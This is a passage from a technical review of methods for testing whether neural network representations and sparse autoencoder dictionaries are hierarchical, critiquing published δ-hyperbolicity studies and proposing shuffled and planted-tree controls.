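A more basic limit is that the method tests for clusters but not for nesting. In one simulation, four clusters lay at the corners of a square, the arrangement that two crossed attributes would produce. In another, they lay at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so all the clusters were equally far apart. The sides were 10 times the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and the data had 1,000 dimensions. The version using the second measure found four significant clusters in all 100 runs of each simulation. Both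 dendrograms would have significant merges at two or more levels, although neither data set has a hierarchy.

The method also needs many points per cluster. Kimes and colleagues tested no branch with fewer than 10 points in their simulations, and that minimum would rule out most families in a dictionary. The method suits hidden states better, since an analyst can collect hundreds of occurrences of each concept. The simulations and theorems use Ward's linkage, which merges the two groups that least increase the total squared distance between points and their group means. Kimes and colleagues say the approach extends to other linkages but its behaviour there needs more study. The method also requires distances that don't change when all the points shift by the same amount. Cosine distance does change, so an analyst would have to scale the vectors to unit length first and use Euclidean distances.

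### Comparing a tree with other structures

Beating a null model shows that a tree is better than one particular alternative without hierarchy. Kemp and Tenenbaum (2008), in *The discovery of structural form*, compare several kinds of structure directly, including trees, rings, chains, grids and partitions into separate groups. For data $D$, a form $F$ such as "tree", and a specific structure $S$ of that form, they look for the combination with the highest probability

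$$P(S,F\mid D) \;\propto\; P(D\mid S)\,P(S\mid F)\,P(F).$$

The first factor is high when neighbouring items in the structure have similar properties. The second penalises forms that are more flexible than necessary. For example, every chain is also a grid, but there are far more grids than chains, so each chain gets a lower probability under the grid form. Kemp and Tenenbaum's method therefore gives the chain form a higher score when both fit equally well.

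This method finds a tree for animals, a ring for colours, a chain for the votes of Supreme Court judges, and a partition for friendships among prisoners. Hierarchical clustering would have produced a tree for all four.

An analyst could apply the method to decoder directions by treating each feature as an item and each coordinate of its vector as a property. But the likelihood treats properties as independent draws, and the coordinates of a network's vectors are often correlated. The analyst could instead start from a table of similarities. Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2018), in *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation*, use such a table as a covariance matrix and sample 2,000 artificial properties from it. Doubling that number roughly doubles the evidence from the data but leaves the penalty for complexity unchanged, so the method accepts more complex structures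 more easily.

The method also returns the best form on its list even if none of them fits well, so a result that favors the tree needs an absolute measure of fit as well. Lake and colleagues point out that even animals don't fit a tree exactly, because people also group them by habitat, size and whether they are predators or prey. A real set of features could easily combine a taxonomy with attributes that cut across it.

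Their alternative drops the list and searches over all possible graphs, with a fixed penalty for each connection. They tested it on artificial data from known structures, with 1,000 properties each and ten runs of the search. The method recovered flat clusters, a ring, a tree and a ring of trees in every run. In chains, it merged the last two items at each end, which saves a connection. Like the noisy trees above, these tests use data with a planted structure, but they also include structures other than trees.

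The resulting graph has no label, so the analyst still has to inspect it to decide whether it is a tree. There is also no general rule for setting the penalty. Lake and colleagues used 6 for most data sets and 18 for two larger ones, because the higher value gave structures that were easier to interpret.

For a small set of features, an analyst can make the same kind of comparison with ordinary least squares. On the cube, a crossed model fits every squared distance exactly with one parameter, the squared distance added by each differing attribute. Average linkage on the same vectors removes at most 28% of the star's squared error on plain distances. On the binary tree, the dendrogram reproduces all the distances, but a crossed model with separate strengths for the main branch, sub-branch and leaf cannot. The sub-branch would have to add 4 to the squared distance within a main branch and nothing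 between main branches, where every squared distance is 6.

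## What published measurements on neural networks show

Researchers have run some of these tests on language, protein and image models, usually by computing Gromov's δ on activations. Few compared their scores with scores from data that lacks a hierarchy, and some published numbers conflict with the formulas printed beside them.

### Token states in ten language models

The largest study is the atlas of Yang and colleagues, which covers ten models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama and Qwen2.5 families. They gave each model 500 maths problems (MATH500), 164 programming tasks (HumanEval), 1,267 sentences with an ambiguous pronoun (WinoGrande) and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). For every prompt and every layer, they took the hidden states of the prompt's tokens, drew 2,000 quadruples, and estimated δ from Euclidean distances. They then divided by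 the largest distance in the sample:

$$\delta_{rel} = \frac{\hat\delta}{\operatorname{diam}}.$$

This gave 818,904 scores. The table shows the medians for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, where a lower score means more tree-like distances.

| Prompts | Embedding layer | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 |
| HumanEval | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 |
| WinoGrande | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 |
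| TruthfulQA | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 |

In every model and on every set of prompts, the median was lower in the final layer than in the middle layers. Increasing model size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters had little effect, changing the pooled median by −0.029 for the base models and +0.035 for the maths models. Among the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, final-layer medians ranged from 0.405 (a Llama model on TruthfulQA) to 0.694 (the Qwen maths model on HumanEval). Qwen's coding model had a lower median than the base model on HumanEval (0.438 against 0.676), but the maths model had a higher median than the base model on maths problems (0.600 against 0.549).

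Yang and colleagues suggest that no single tree fits the distances in middle layers because those layers have to represent word identity, grammar, context and the task all at once. They suggest that the final layer then compresses this information into what the model needs to predict the next token, but add that their measurements don't establish this mechanism.

The reported values are too large for the printed formula. That formula omits the factor of 2, so it gives at most 0.293 for Euclidean distances and at most 0.5 for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Every median in the table exceeds 0.293, and the middle-layer medians are about twice 0.5. The missing factor of 2 doesn't explain this. If the numbers were 2δ divided by the diameter, the Euclidean limit would be 0.586, which is below all the middle-layer medians and three of the four final-layer ones.

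A follow-up experiment in the same paper has the same problem. Yang and colleagues had the base and coding models write solutions to 50 HumanEval tasks and scored the hidden states of the generated code. The coding model again scored lower, with a median of 0.423 against 0.676. When they repeated the comparison with every hidden state scaled to unit length, the difference was −0.308, which is too large for two scores that both lie between 0 and 0.293.

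Several departures from the formula could produce scores near 1, and they affect the ranking of layers differently. Squared distances with the factor of 2 can't give a score above 1, but a score of 0.995 would then require a typical prompt to have four tokens at the corners of an almost perfect square, as wide as the whole set of tokens. Subtracting the smallest of the three sums from the largest, instead of the middle one, also gives scores near 1 when two tight pairs of tokens lie far apart. Those distances fit a tree almost exactly, so the middle layers could then be the most tree-like. The paper doesn't link to its code or otherwise show which calculation produced the numbers. Until someone checks the code, the ranking of layers is not evidence for or against hierarchy.

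Even with a correct calculation, the results would still be somewhat unclear because the paper doesn't state whether $\hat\delta$ is the largest or the average value over the sampled quadruples. This matters because prompts differ in length. A sample of 2,000 covers about 16% of the 12,650 quadruples in a 25-token prompt, but about 0.003% of the 65 million in a 200-token prompt. Yang and colleagues grouped prompts by length and found that HumanEval and WinoGrande still scored higher than MATH500 for the base model in every group.

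The paper mentions one control, a network with random weights, in its limitations section, but gives no scores for it. The control covered one architecture, one random initialisation and two sets of prompts. Yang and colleagues regard it as initial evidence that the measurements depend on learned weights. Random vectors would be a useful second control. For random vectors in a few thousand dimensions, the average δ divided by the diameter is below 0.01, so scores of 0.4 to 0.7 would mean that every layer is far less tree-like than random vectors.

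The study also didn't compare the hidden states with any particular tree. The result for the coding model would be more informative if the distances between its tokens followed the nested structure that a parser can extract from code. Differences between families are also hard to interpret. A test across the six larger models gave a p-value below $10^{-300}$, but it used thousands of prompts and only six models. The p-value shows that these six models differ, but it provides little evidence about Llama and Qwen models in general.

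### Protein language models

Chourasia, Ali and Patterson (2025), in *Uncovering Hierarchical Structure in LLM Embeddings with δ-Hyperbolicity, Ultrametricity, and Neighbor Joining*, studied SeqVec, ESM-2, TAPE and ProtT5, four models that turn a protein's amino acid sequence into a vector. One data set contained 186 proteins, half of which bind to DNA. The other two contained 949 and 901 short proteins, labelled by their activity against breast and lung cancer cells. The cancer sets are probably not independent, since the 750 inactive proteins in each have identical length statistics.

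For each model, they averaged δ over random quadruples, first with Euclidean distances and then with distances in the Poincaré ball, the higher-dimensional version of the Poincaré disk. They did not divide δ by the diameter or any other measure of scale. ProtT5 had the lowest Euclidean δ on all three data sets, so they concluded that its vectors were the most tree-like. With Poincaré distances, ProtT5 had the highest δ on all three.

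The paper contains enough information to remove most of the effect of scale, because of how it uses neighbour joining. Chourasia and colleagues didn't build the trees. They computed the method's $Q$ value for every pair and reported the average size of these values, treating a lower average as more tree-like. But averaging the formula for $Q$ over all pairs of $n$ items gives

$$\operatorname{mean} Q = (n-2)\,\bar d - 2(n-1)\,\bar d = -n\,\bar d,$$

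where $\bar d$ is the mean distance. By the triangle inequality no $Q$ value is positive, so the average size of $Q$ is exactly $n\bar d$. This score measures how far apart the vectors are and contains no information about trees. Dividing it by $n$ gives the mean distance, which can then serve to rescale δ.

| Data and model | δ, Euclidean | δ, Poincaré | δ / mean distance, Euclidean | δ / mean distance, Poincaré |
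|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA binding: SeqVec | 1.62 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| DNA binding: ESM-2 | 0.87 | 0.018 | 0.176 | 0.176 |
| DNA binding: TAPE | 0.42 | 0.003 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| DNA binding: ProtT5 | 0.042 | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| Lung cancer: SeqVec | 0.59 | 0.0026 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| Lung cancer: ESM-2 | 1.09 | 0.0016 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Lung cancer: TAPE | 0.59 | 0.0040 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
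| Lung cancer: ProtT5 | 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.040 | 0.038 |

After rescaling, the two distances rank the models in the same order within each data set. ProtT5 had scored last under Poincaré distance only because its vectors were much farther apart than the others' (a mean distance of 3.0 on the DNA-binding proteins, against 0.09 to 0.16). SeqVec, which the paper describes as the least tree-like model, has the lowest rescaled score on the lung cancer proteins. The figures for the breast cancer proteins are nearly the same.

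The Poincaré and Euclidean distances agree closely on the cancer data because most of the vectors lie near the centre of the ball, where the Poincaré distance is about twice the Euclidean one. The Poincaré scores on this data are therefore little more than Euclidean scores on shrunken vectors. The Poincaré formula only works for vectors shorter than 1, and the paper doesn't explain how the vectors were scaled to meet that condition.

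There is a further problem with δ itself. For four points $a$, $b$, $c$ and $w$, the definition in the paper requires δ to be at least $\min\{(a|b)_w, (b|c)_w\} - (a|c)_w$. The printed algorithm computes the same expression with the opposite sign and averages it over random quadruples. If the three Gromov products in increasing order are $g_1 \le g_2 \le g_3$, each is equally likely to be $(a|c)_w$, and the algorithm returns $g_1 - g_2$, $g_2 - g_1$ or $g_3 - g_1$ accordingly. The first two cancel, so the average is

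$$\frac{g_3 - g_1}{3} = \frac{L - S}{6}.$$

The printed algorithm computes a sixth of the range of the three sums, which doesn't involve the gap between the two largest sums, the quantity that the four-point condition restricts. For the example tree with the longer physics edge, whose sums are 10, 20 and 20, the algorithm gives 1.67, although δ is 0. For the square of crossed attributes, it gives 0.14, although δ is 0.41.

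The paper's results suggest that the algorithm ran as printed. If the three sums are independent draws from a normal distribution, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is about 0.8 for the true δ and about 2.3 for the printed algorithm's output. The ratio is between 1.9 and 2.3 in all 24 rows of the paper's results. This isn't proof, because heavy-tailed distances could also raise the ratio for the true δ. If the algorithm did run as printed, the rescaled columns in the table measure how much the sums vary relative to the mean distance, and they don't rank the models by tree-likeness.

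Chourasia and colleagues ran controls with known structure. The average δ was 0.32 (standard deviation 0.19) for random points on a sphere, 0.31 (0.25) for a densely connected random graph, and 0.29 (0.33) for random points in the Poincaré disk. They interpreted the disk's slightly lower value as a sign of its tree-like geometry, but the averages differ by much less than their standard deviations, so the test did not distinguish a hyperbolic space from two spaces that are not tree-like. Dividing δ by the diameter would probably have helped, because points near the edge of the disk can be many units apart, while points on the unit sphere are at most 2 apart.

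The sphere's δ is also surprising, because the paper describes the points as lying in a high-dimensional space, where distances concentrate, which should make δ very small. A rough calculation gives an average δ of about 0.28 for an ordinary sphere in three dimensions but only 0.015 in 768 dimensions.

The paper's main practical claim is that more tree-like vectors make better inputs for classifiers. ProtT5 did best on the DNA-binding proteins, but the best classifier on the lung cancer proteins used ESM-2, which had the highest Euclidean δ of the four models. The paper attributes this to ESM-2's low Poincaré δ on the cancer data. Explaining one result with Euclidean distances and another with Poincaré distances makes it easy to find agreement with the claim, especially with only four models.

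### Low δ as a reason to use hyperbolic models

The volume of hyperbolic space grows exponentially with radius, which gives a tree with many branches the room it needs as it grows. Many papers therefore measure δ on ordinary features and recommend a hyperbolic network if δ is low.

Zhou and colleagues measured relative δ for recordings of brain activity, eye movements, muscle activity, speech and facial video. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.30 on the raw data and from 0.16 to 0.29 on the output of their encoders. They concluded that all the types of recording are hierarchical, since every value was below 0.3, and that this confirms that they are suitable for hyperbolic embedding. The 0.3 cut-off is about half the Euclidean maximum, and they did not compare the recordings with random or flat data in the main experiments.

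They also report that the network learned stronger curvature for recordings with lower δ. On their emotion data, δ was 0.160 for brain activity, 0.278 for video and 0.293 for audio, and the learned curvatures were −2.34, −2.29 and −1.91. With only three types of recording, chance alone would produce this ordering one time in six.

Zhou and colleagues raised accuracy on the emotion task from 60.3% to 74.2% by replacing the Euclidean encoder with a hyperbolic one while keeping Euclidean fusion. This is evidence that the hyperbolic network works, though part of the gain may come from the new encoder's normalisation step, which aligns data from different people. The improvement doesn't show that the recordings form a hierarchy, because a network can perform better for many reasons.

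*Lorentz Framework for Semantic Segmentation* makes the same inference for networks that label each pixel of an image. Encoder features from two such networks had a relative δ of 0.22 to 0.26, which the paper interprets as strong hyperbolicity because the values are much closer to 0 than to 1. δ also fell across the four stages of one encoder (0.31, 0.24, 0.18 and 0.18), which the paper attributes to the later stages capturing more global meaning.

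Distance concentration is another possible explanation, because the four stages have 64, 128, 320 and 512 dimensions. For 1,000 random vectors and a single base point, the expected score falls from roughly 0.4 in 64 dimensions to 0.18 in 512, which is about what the last stage scores. The earlier stages score lower than random vectors would, which could be due to hierarchy or to neighbouring pixels having nearly identical features.

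The comparison reverses for the paper's larger encoders. Their features, which have 1,024 to 2,048 coordinates, scored between 0.23 and 0.33, while random vectors with that many coordinates would score between about 0.09 and 0.13. The features' effective dimension is probably lower than their number of coordinates, so a fair baseline would be higher. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the features are more or less tree-like than random vectors of the same effective dimension.

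For language models, *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* bases a similar argument partly on word frequency. In its analysis, common tokens such as "the" have embeddings near the origin, while rarer tokens such as "apple" lie farther out. This resembles a tree with general words at its root, but it doesn't imply a hierarchy. If the tokens point in unrelated, nearly orthogonal directions, the squared distance between tokens of length $r_i$ and $r_j$ is about $r_i^2 + r_j^2$. That is the path length in a star whose edges have lengths $r_i^2$ and $r_j^2$, so the squared distances can satisfy the four-point condition without any branching beyond the origin.

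*Shedding Light on Problems with Hyperbolic Graph Learning* (Katsman and Gilbert, 2024) compared hyperbolic and simple Euclidean graph neural networks, which learn from data arranged as nodes and links. With a similar number of parameters and the same training conditions, the Euclidean networks performed as well as the hyperbolic ones or better in most cases, even on graphs whose δ matches that of a perfect tree. The paper attributed earlier reports of a hyperbolic advantage to weak baselines, faulty modelling assumptions and misleading measures of how hyperbolic a data set is.

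This result fits the earlier point that squared Euclidean distances can reproduce a tree exactly, given enough dimensions. Hyperbolic space can save dimensions, but that matters little when a network already has hundreds of them. *Hyperbolic Graph Neural Networks Under the Microscope* (2026) examines another factor, the task. If the labels being predicted don't follow the branches of the tree, a space that represents the tree well has no obvious advantage.

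The case for hyperbolic space is stronger when the tree is known in advance and the model has few dimensions. *Learning Structured Representations with Hyperbolic Embeddings* starts from a given tree of image labels and trains the network to match it. The training loss subtracts the cophenetic correlation between the tree's distances and the distances between class averages, so training directly rewards a higher correlation. The paper reports that low-dimensional hyperbolic features trained this way distorted the tree less than Euclidean features with many more dimensions. A high correlation in such a network shows that training succeeded and isn't evidence that the images had this hierarchy to begin with.

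### Directions for nested concepts

Park and colleagues tested whether the step from a parent concept's vector to its child's is orthogonal to the parent's vector, as in the earlier example of bird and owl. This is a more specific prediction than general tree-likeness. They used the unembedding layer, the last layer of a language model, which has one vector for each token and uses it to score that token as the next word. They estimated a vector for each WordNet concept from the tokens that belong to it.

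This kind of orthogonality can appear without any hierarchy in the model. Suppose a parent concept has $m$ tokens, a child has $k$ of those same tokens, and all the token vectors are orthogonal with length 1. The vectors then have no structure at all. If we estimate each concept by the average of its tokens, the parent's average $\bar p$ has squared length $1/m$. Its inner product with the child's average $\bar c$ is

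$$\bar p\cdot\bar c = \frac{k}{mk} = \frac1m,$$

so $\bar p\cdot(\bar c - \bar p) = 0$ exactly. The two averages even look related, because their cosine is $\sqrt{k/m}$, which is 0.45 when the child has a fifth of the parent's tokens. The averages pass the test because the child's tokens are also among the parent's. Park and colleagues used a more elaborate estimate than a plain average, but it also draws on tokens that parent and child share.

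One control is to shuffle the tokens among the concepts while keeping the size and nesting of each group. If the shuffled concepts pass the test as well as the real ones, the orthogonality is not evidence that the geometry reflects meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique published on the forum LessWrong in 2024, used controls of this kind. It reported that pairs of opposite concepts were also orthogonal, and that random groups of words formed the same regular shapes that Park and colleagues had found for categories.

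A small change makes the test more demanding. The analyst can estimate the parent only from tokens that don't belong to the child. With the same structureless vectors and $m'$ such tokens, the cosine between the parent's average and the step to the child is then

$$-\sqrt{\frac{k}{k+m'}},$$

which is −0.45 for 10 child tokens and 40 others. If the tokens really share a parent component, the parent's average is close to that component and the cosine stays near zero. The same idea applies to any test that uses class means for both parents and children, including tests on hidden states.

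The critique doesn't show that language models lack a hierarchy. Randomly reassigning tokens to concepts would remove the coarse-to-fine pattern that Nava and Wyart found in the principal components. The pattern also comes from distances across the whole set instead of one angle per pair of concepts, so overlapping estimates can't produce it.

The method of Park and colleagues is also limited to single-token concepts, so it can't test whether "Babe Ruth" sits below "baseball player", as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out. That paper studies such multi-token names in the intermediate layers, using a framework called Linear Hierarchical Encoding. Like the structural probe, a linear encoding can show only that the hierarchy is recoverable from the activations.

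### Decoder directions

No published study appears to have tested the decoder directions of a sparse dictionary using the ultrametric inequality, the four-point condition, Gromov's δ or cophenetic correlation, although one may exist. Researchers have measured other properties of those directions.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares features that fire on a single token with other features that fire in the same layer. One of its measures is the average cosine between the decoder directions of the single-token features, divided by the same average for the other features. A ratio above 1 means the single-token features are more tightly clustered. The ratio can detect one flat cluster, but not a hierarchy within or above it. It is also unstable if decoder directions are nearly orthogonal on average, since both averages are then close to zero. If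 the second average were 0.001, increasing it by 0.001 would halve the ratio, and decreasing it by 0.001 would make the ratio undefined.

The same paper estimates the intrinsic dimension of the decoder directions from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. It also measures how well the 50 main directions of variation in one layer's dictionary line up with those in the next. Neither measurement tests for tree structure, but the intrinsic dimension indicates how strongly distances should concentrate, so an analyst could use it to build a null model.

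*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) comes closer to the kind of study that a tree test would need. It compares the dictionaries of 40 released sparse autoencoders with controls that have the same number of columns and dimensions. It measures leverage, which describes how much an individual column contributes to the space that all the columns span. The paper first scales every column to unit length, in both the dictionaries and the controls. It reports that rescaling columns without changing their directions can alter the measurement by more than any of the 40 dictionaries exceeds its control.

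A tree test needs the same precaution. The paper also warns that dead features distort leverage, because each one changes the leverage of every other column. Dead features can also distort a tree score.

The study used only the decoder matrices, without running a language model or training a dictionary. A first tree test on random quadruples from the same 40 dictionaries would take about as little compute, with the shape-matched controls as the weakest null model. An analyst would still have to run text through the model to find the dead features or to choose more informative quadruples from an outside list of concepts.

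## Testing a dictionary that was trained with a tree built in

Some researchers build a hierarchy into the dictionary during training. Such a dictionary has parent and child features whatever data it is trained on, so its scores may reflect the network, the training method or both. To tell these effects apart, an analyst has to work out which scores the design controls, then run tests that the same design would fail if trained on data without a hierarchy.

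### How three designs build the tree

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, start with an ordinary autoencoder whose features serve as parents. Each parent has its own small autoencoder, which holds 16 or 64 children in the main experiments. The small autoencoder works in a subspace of 4 or 8 dimensions, runs only when the parent fires, and keeps only the strongest child. The loss adds the error of the full reconstruction to a tenth of the error when the parents alone reconstruct the activation. The paper abbreviates the design to H-SAE and calls each small autoencoder an expert. This report calls the design an "expert autoencoder" to avoid confusion with the next one.

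HSAE, from Luo and colleagues, trains four complete autoencoders at once, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features. Each has to reconstruct the activation by itself. Every 5,000 steps, each finer feature takes the coarser feature with the most similar encoder vector as its parent, and the 20% with the weakest matches get none. The loss then includes a term for each parent,

$$\Big\lVert f_p\,d_p - \sum_{c} f_c\,d_c \Big\rVert^2,$$

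where $f$ is a feature's strength, $d$ is its decoder direction and the sum covers the parent's children. This term has a weight of 0.01. Training also replaces a parent's contribution with the sum of its children's contributions, at random, 5% of the time. (The printed formula does this 95% of the time, which appears to be a slip.)

Tree SAE, from Cao and colleagues, divides one dictionary into two or four layers. A feature can have a parent in any earlier layer, and the architecture sets the feature's activation to zero whenever that parent is inactive. The loss sums the reconstruction errors from using the first layer alone, the first two layers, and so on.

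Tree SAE assigns children according to how much error remains when each parent fires. If one parent has 12 units of accumulated error and another has 4, and there are four children to assign, the first parent gets three and the second gets one. A parent's number of children therefore reflects its remaining error and may have little to do with how many kinds of thing it covers.

Cao and colleagues also define a reconstruction condition for parent and child. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens. The probe's direction $d_c^*$ stands for the child's true concept, and the score is

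$$S_{res} = \min\{\,d_c^*\cdot d_c,\;\; d_c^*\cdot d_p\,\}.$$

A high score requires both columns to point partly towards the concept. In the experiments, a pair passes if both are among the five dictionary columns that align best with the probe.

### Opposite geometries from the same hierarchy

In the earlier model, a biology passage has the activation $p + r_1$ and a physics passage has $p + r_2$, where $p$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. If the two kinds of passage are equally common and each design uses one parent and two children for them, the best single column for the parent points along their average activation, $p + (r_1 + r_2)/2$.

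In HSAE, the finer autoencoder has to reconstruct the passages without the parent, and the sparsest way to do this is to use the columns $p + r_1$ and $p + r_2$. In the other two designs, the children are added to the parent, so they only have to supply what it leaves out, which is $(r_1 - r_2)/2$ for biology and $(r_2 - r_1)/2$ for physics. The table gives the distances between columns of unit length.

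| Design | Parent to child | Sibling to sibling | Between families |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSAE | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Expert autoencoder, Tree SAE | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

The triple biology, physics and tennis satisfies the ultrametric inequality in HSAE and violates it in the other two designs. For a quadruple of two siblings and two features from other families, $\delta_q$ is 0 in HSAE and 1 in the others. With ten equally common children instead of two, siblings in Tree SAE would be 1.49 apart, still farther than unrelated features. Real training may not reach these ideal solutions, but the example shows that the sign of the result can depend on the design alone.

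Measurements on Tree SAE agree with one part of this. Among pairs where the parent always fires with the child, Cao and colleagues found an average absolute cosine of 0.044 between the two columns, compared with 0.060 in an ordinary TopK autoencoder. They used GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, and random directions in that space would average about 0.029. A child is therefore almost as far from its parent as from an unrelated feature.

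### Scores that cannot count as evidence

HSAE's parent term directly rewards several of the scores an analyst might use. If one child fires together with its parent, the term equals $f_p^2 + f_c^2 - 2f_pf_c\cos\theta$, which falls as the two columns move closer together. Children close to the same parent are also close to each other: if two siblings each have a cosine of 0.9 with the parent, their cosine with each other is at least 0.62. The term also rewards nested firing, because a child that fires without its parent adds $f_c^2$ to the loss.

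The choice of parent adds a smaller bias. The largest of 2,048 cosines between random directions in 2,304 dimensions is about 0.07, so even random features would appear slightly related to their parents. HSAE's training produces high parent–child and sibling cosines, short-based triples made of siblings, and nested firing.

In the expert autoencoder, the gate lets a child fire only when its parent fires, so the share of a child's activations on which its parent also fires is always 1. Siblings never fire together because the design keeps only the strongest child. This rule also selects a child every time the parent fires, although Muchane and colleagues note that, in a version trained on word vectors, the selected child is usually weak.

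The small subspace places siblings close together even before training. Among 16 random directions in four dimensions, a typical direction has a cosine of about 0.8 with its nearest neighbour, compared with about 0.1 among 262,000 random directions in 2,304 dimensions. Hierarchical clustering would therefore merge siblings first even if the autoencoder had random weights.

An analyst could add each child's column to its parent's column before computing distances. This is closer to the theory behind the design, in which "corgi" is "dog" plus a refinement, and in the example it recovers $p + r_1$ and $p + r_2$. But siblings then share a parent vector by definition, so even random, equally long columns produce the geometry of fully absorbed families, which earlier gave a cophenetic correlation of about 0.98.

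Tree SAE fixes nested firing in the same way, and its loss pushes parent and child columns towards a right angle, so passing a test for orthogonality between a parent and the step to its child is no evidence here. Training also targets the reconstruction condition. For a single concept and perpendicular columns, Cao and colleagues approximate the loss as $2 - 2S_p^2 - S_c^2$, where $S_p$ and $S_c$ are the parent's and child's cosines with the concept. This penalises a parent unrelated to the concept. But perpendicular columns also require $S_p^2 + S_c^2 \le 1$, so the loss is lowest at $S_p = 1$ and $S_c = 0$, where the parent alone has learned the concept and $S_{res}$ is 0. The loss therefore raises the parent's half of the score but does not guarantee a high score overall.

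A gated dictionary can still do badly on some firing scores. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) propose several such scores for dictionaries of image features. One measures how often the parent fires at least as strongly as the child when both are active. Another detects partial absorption by computing the rank correlation between the parent's strength and that of its strongest child, over inputs where at least one child fires. Grandien and colleagues report that both partial and complete absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies they evaluated.

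### What the three papers offer as evidence

Muchane and colleagues trained their autoencoders on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The expert autoencoder reconstructed the activations better than a flat TopK autoencoder with as many top-level features, and it needed little extra computation. It also showed less absorption. They then took the same sentence in two languages and compared the eight strongest features on the last token. For English and French, the number of features that appeared in only one of the two lists fell from 9.8 out of 16 with the flat autoencoder to 8.4 with the expert one. Across all six language pairs, it fell by 1.3 to 1.8.

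The evidence for hierarchy consists of selected examples, such as a marriage feature with children for divorce and engagement. The numerical results could all occur even if the activations did not form a tree. Reconstruction improves partly because more features can be active at once. The tree-structured dictionary has 32 active parents and up to 32 active children, while the flat autoencoder appears to have had 32 active features in total.

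An ablation in the same paper is close to a control. Muchane and colleagues trained the architecture on Gemma's raw unembedding vectors, without first rescaling them to equalise their variance in every direction. The resulting features had no coherent meaning, but the architecture still produced a full set of parents and children.

Luo and colleagues compared HSAE with four autoencoders that they trained separately and whose parents they matched afterwards. On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, a parent fired on 76.9% of its child's activations in HSAE, against 66.2% in the separate autoencoders. They also predicted that a parent would fire whenever any of its children did. Wrong predictions per token fell from 36.1 with the separate autoencoders to 21.3 with HSAE, but rose to 29.7 when they removed HSAE's parent term. A language model judged more parent-child pairs valid in HSAE than in the separate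 autoencoders.

The two sets of autoencoders saw the same data and differed only in training, so these gains measure what the training method added. The 66.2% for separate autoencoders is more informative about Gemma, because no loss rewarded it. In Qwen3 4B, the figures were 34.7% for HSAE and 30.9% for separate autoencoders, so most children in that model fired without their parents.

Luo and colleagues also infer that concepts branch in more than two ways, because limiting each parent to two children raised the number of errors from 21.3 to 22.8. But each level has exactly twice as many features as the one above, so parents average two children when every feature has a parent. The limit allows fewer ways to assign children to parents, so we would expect a slightly worse fit on almost any data.

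Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from each dictionary and checked how many of their children met the reconstruction condition. Tree SAE had substantially more parent-child pairs that met it than TopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit autoencoders, though some of its assigned pairs failed. Siblings fired together at an average rate below 3%.

Their most useful result for testing is that two features can fire in a nested pattern without being related, as with the time feature and its political child. For ten apparent children of the feature that fired on 20% of tokens, the parent's column ranked only within the top 20,000 of about 24,600 columns by alignment with the child's concept.

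The gate can encourage such pairs, because even a faint parent activation lets the child fire. If a parent fires with strength 0.1 on a token that has nothing to do with its column, this adds about 0.01 to the squared error after each of two layers, but the child might then remove an error of 1.

The reconstruction condition isn't sufficient on its own either. For a feature that fires on "Monday", a column for numerical prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" aligned better with the concept than the time feature's column did.

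None of the three papers appears to have trained its design on data without a hierarchy. The closest published test is by Korznikov and colleagues, who used artificial data with no hierarchy. When some features were much more common than others, a Matryoshka autoencoder, which assigns no parents, explained as much of the variance as the flat designs. Its nested structure shifted recovery slightly towards features of medium frequency. A hierarchical design can therefore reconstruct data well even when there is no hierarchy to find, although Korznikov and colleagues did not score a tree.

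### Training the same design on data without a hierarchy

An analyst can build control activations that keep the real features' frequencies and strengths but remove the relations between them:

1. Train a flat dictionary on the real activations and record every feature's strength on a large sample of tokens.
2. Shuffle each feature's strengths across tokens, separately from the other features. Each feature keeps its firing rate, but no feature's firing is nested in another's except by chance.
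3. Replace the decoder columns with random unit vectors, multiply them by the shuffled strengths, and add noise with the covariance of the flat dictionary's reconstruction errors.
4. Train the tree design on these activations with the same settings and compute every score in the same way.

The real and control scores are then directly comparable. HSAE cut the number of wrong predictions by 41% on Gemma. If it also cut them by about 41% on the shuffled activations, the published improvement would not be evidence of a hierarchy in Gemma. A much smaller cut would mean that the parent term depends on relations in the real activations.

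Shuffling each feature separately removes every relation between features, including those that make flat clusters, so a control for deeper levels has to keep the clusters. The analyst can shuffle each family as a unit, which preserves the joint firing pattern within families but makes the families independent of one another. If the dictionary design still produces grandparents as convincing as those from the real activations, the upper levels come from the method.

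The analyst should also train the design on activations with a planted tree. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes a suitable tree with 20 nodes. Each node is a unit vector in 20 dimensions, except the root, which is the zero vector. Siblings never fire together, and each input is the sum of one or two active nodes with strengths near 1.5. Firing the same vectors independently at the same rates gives a matching set without a hierarchy. The design should recover the planted parents in the first set and score near chance in the second.

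### Reassigning the parents

Another test keeps the trained features but assigns the children to new parents at random, keeping the number of children per parent the same. This is simple in HSAE because no gate connects the levels. About 50 coarse features and 50 finer ones fire on each token, and about 40 of the finer ones have parents if assigned and unassigned features fire equally often. With random parents, only about one of those 40 would have an active parent, giving around 88 wrong predictions per token. HSAE's 21.3 and the 36.1 for separate autoencoders are both far lower, so the links are not arbitrary.

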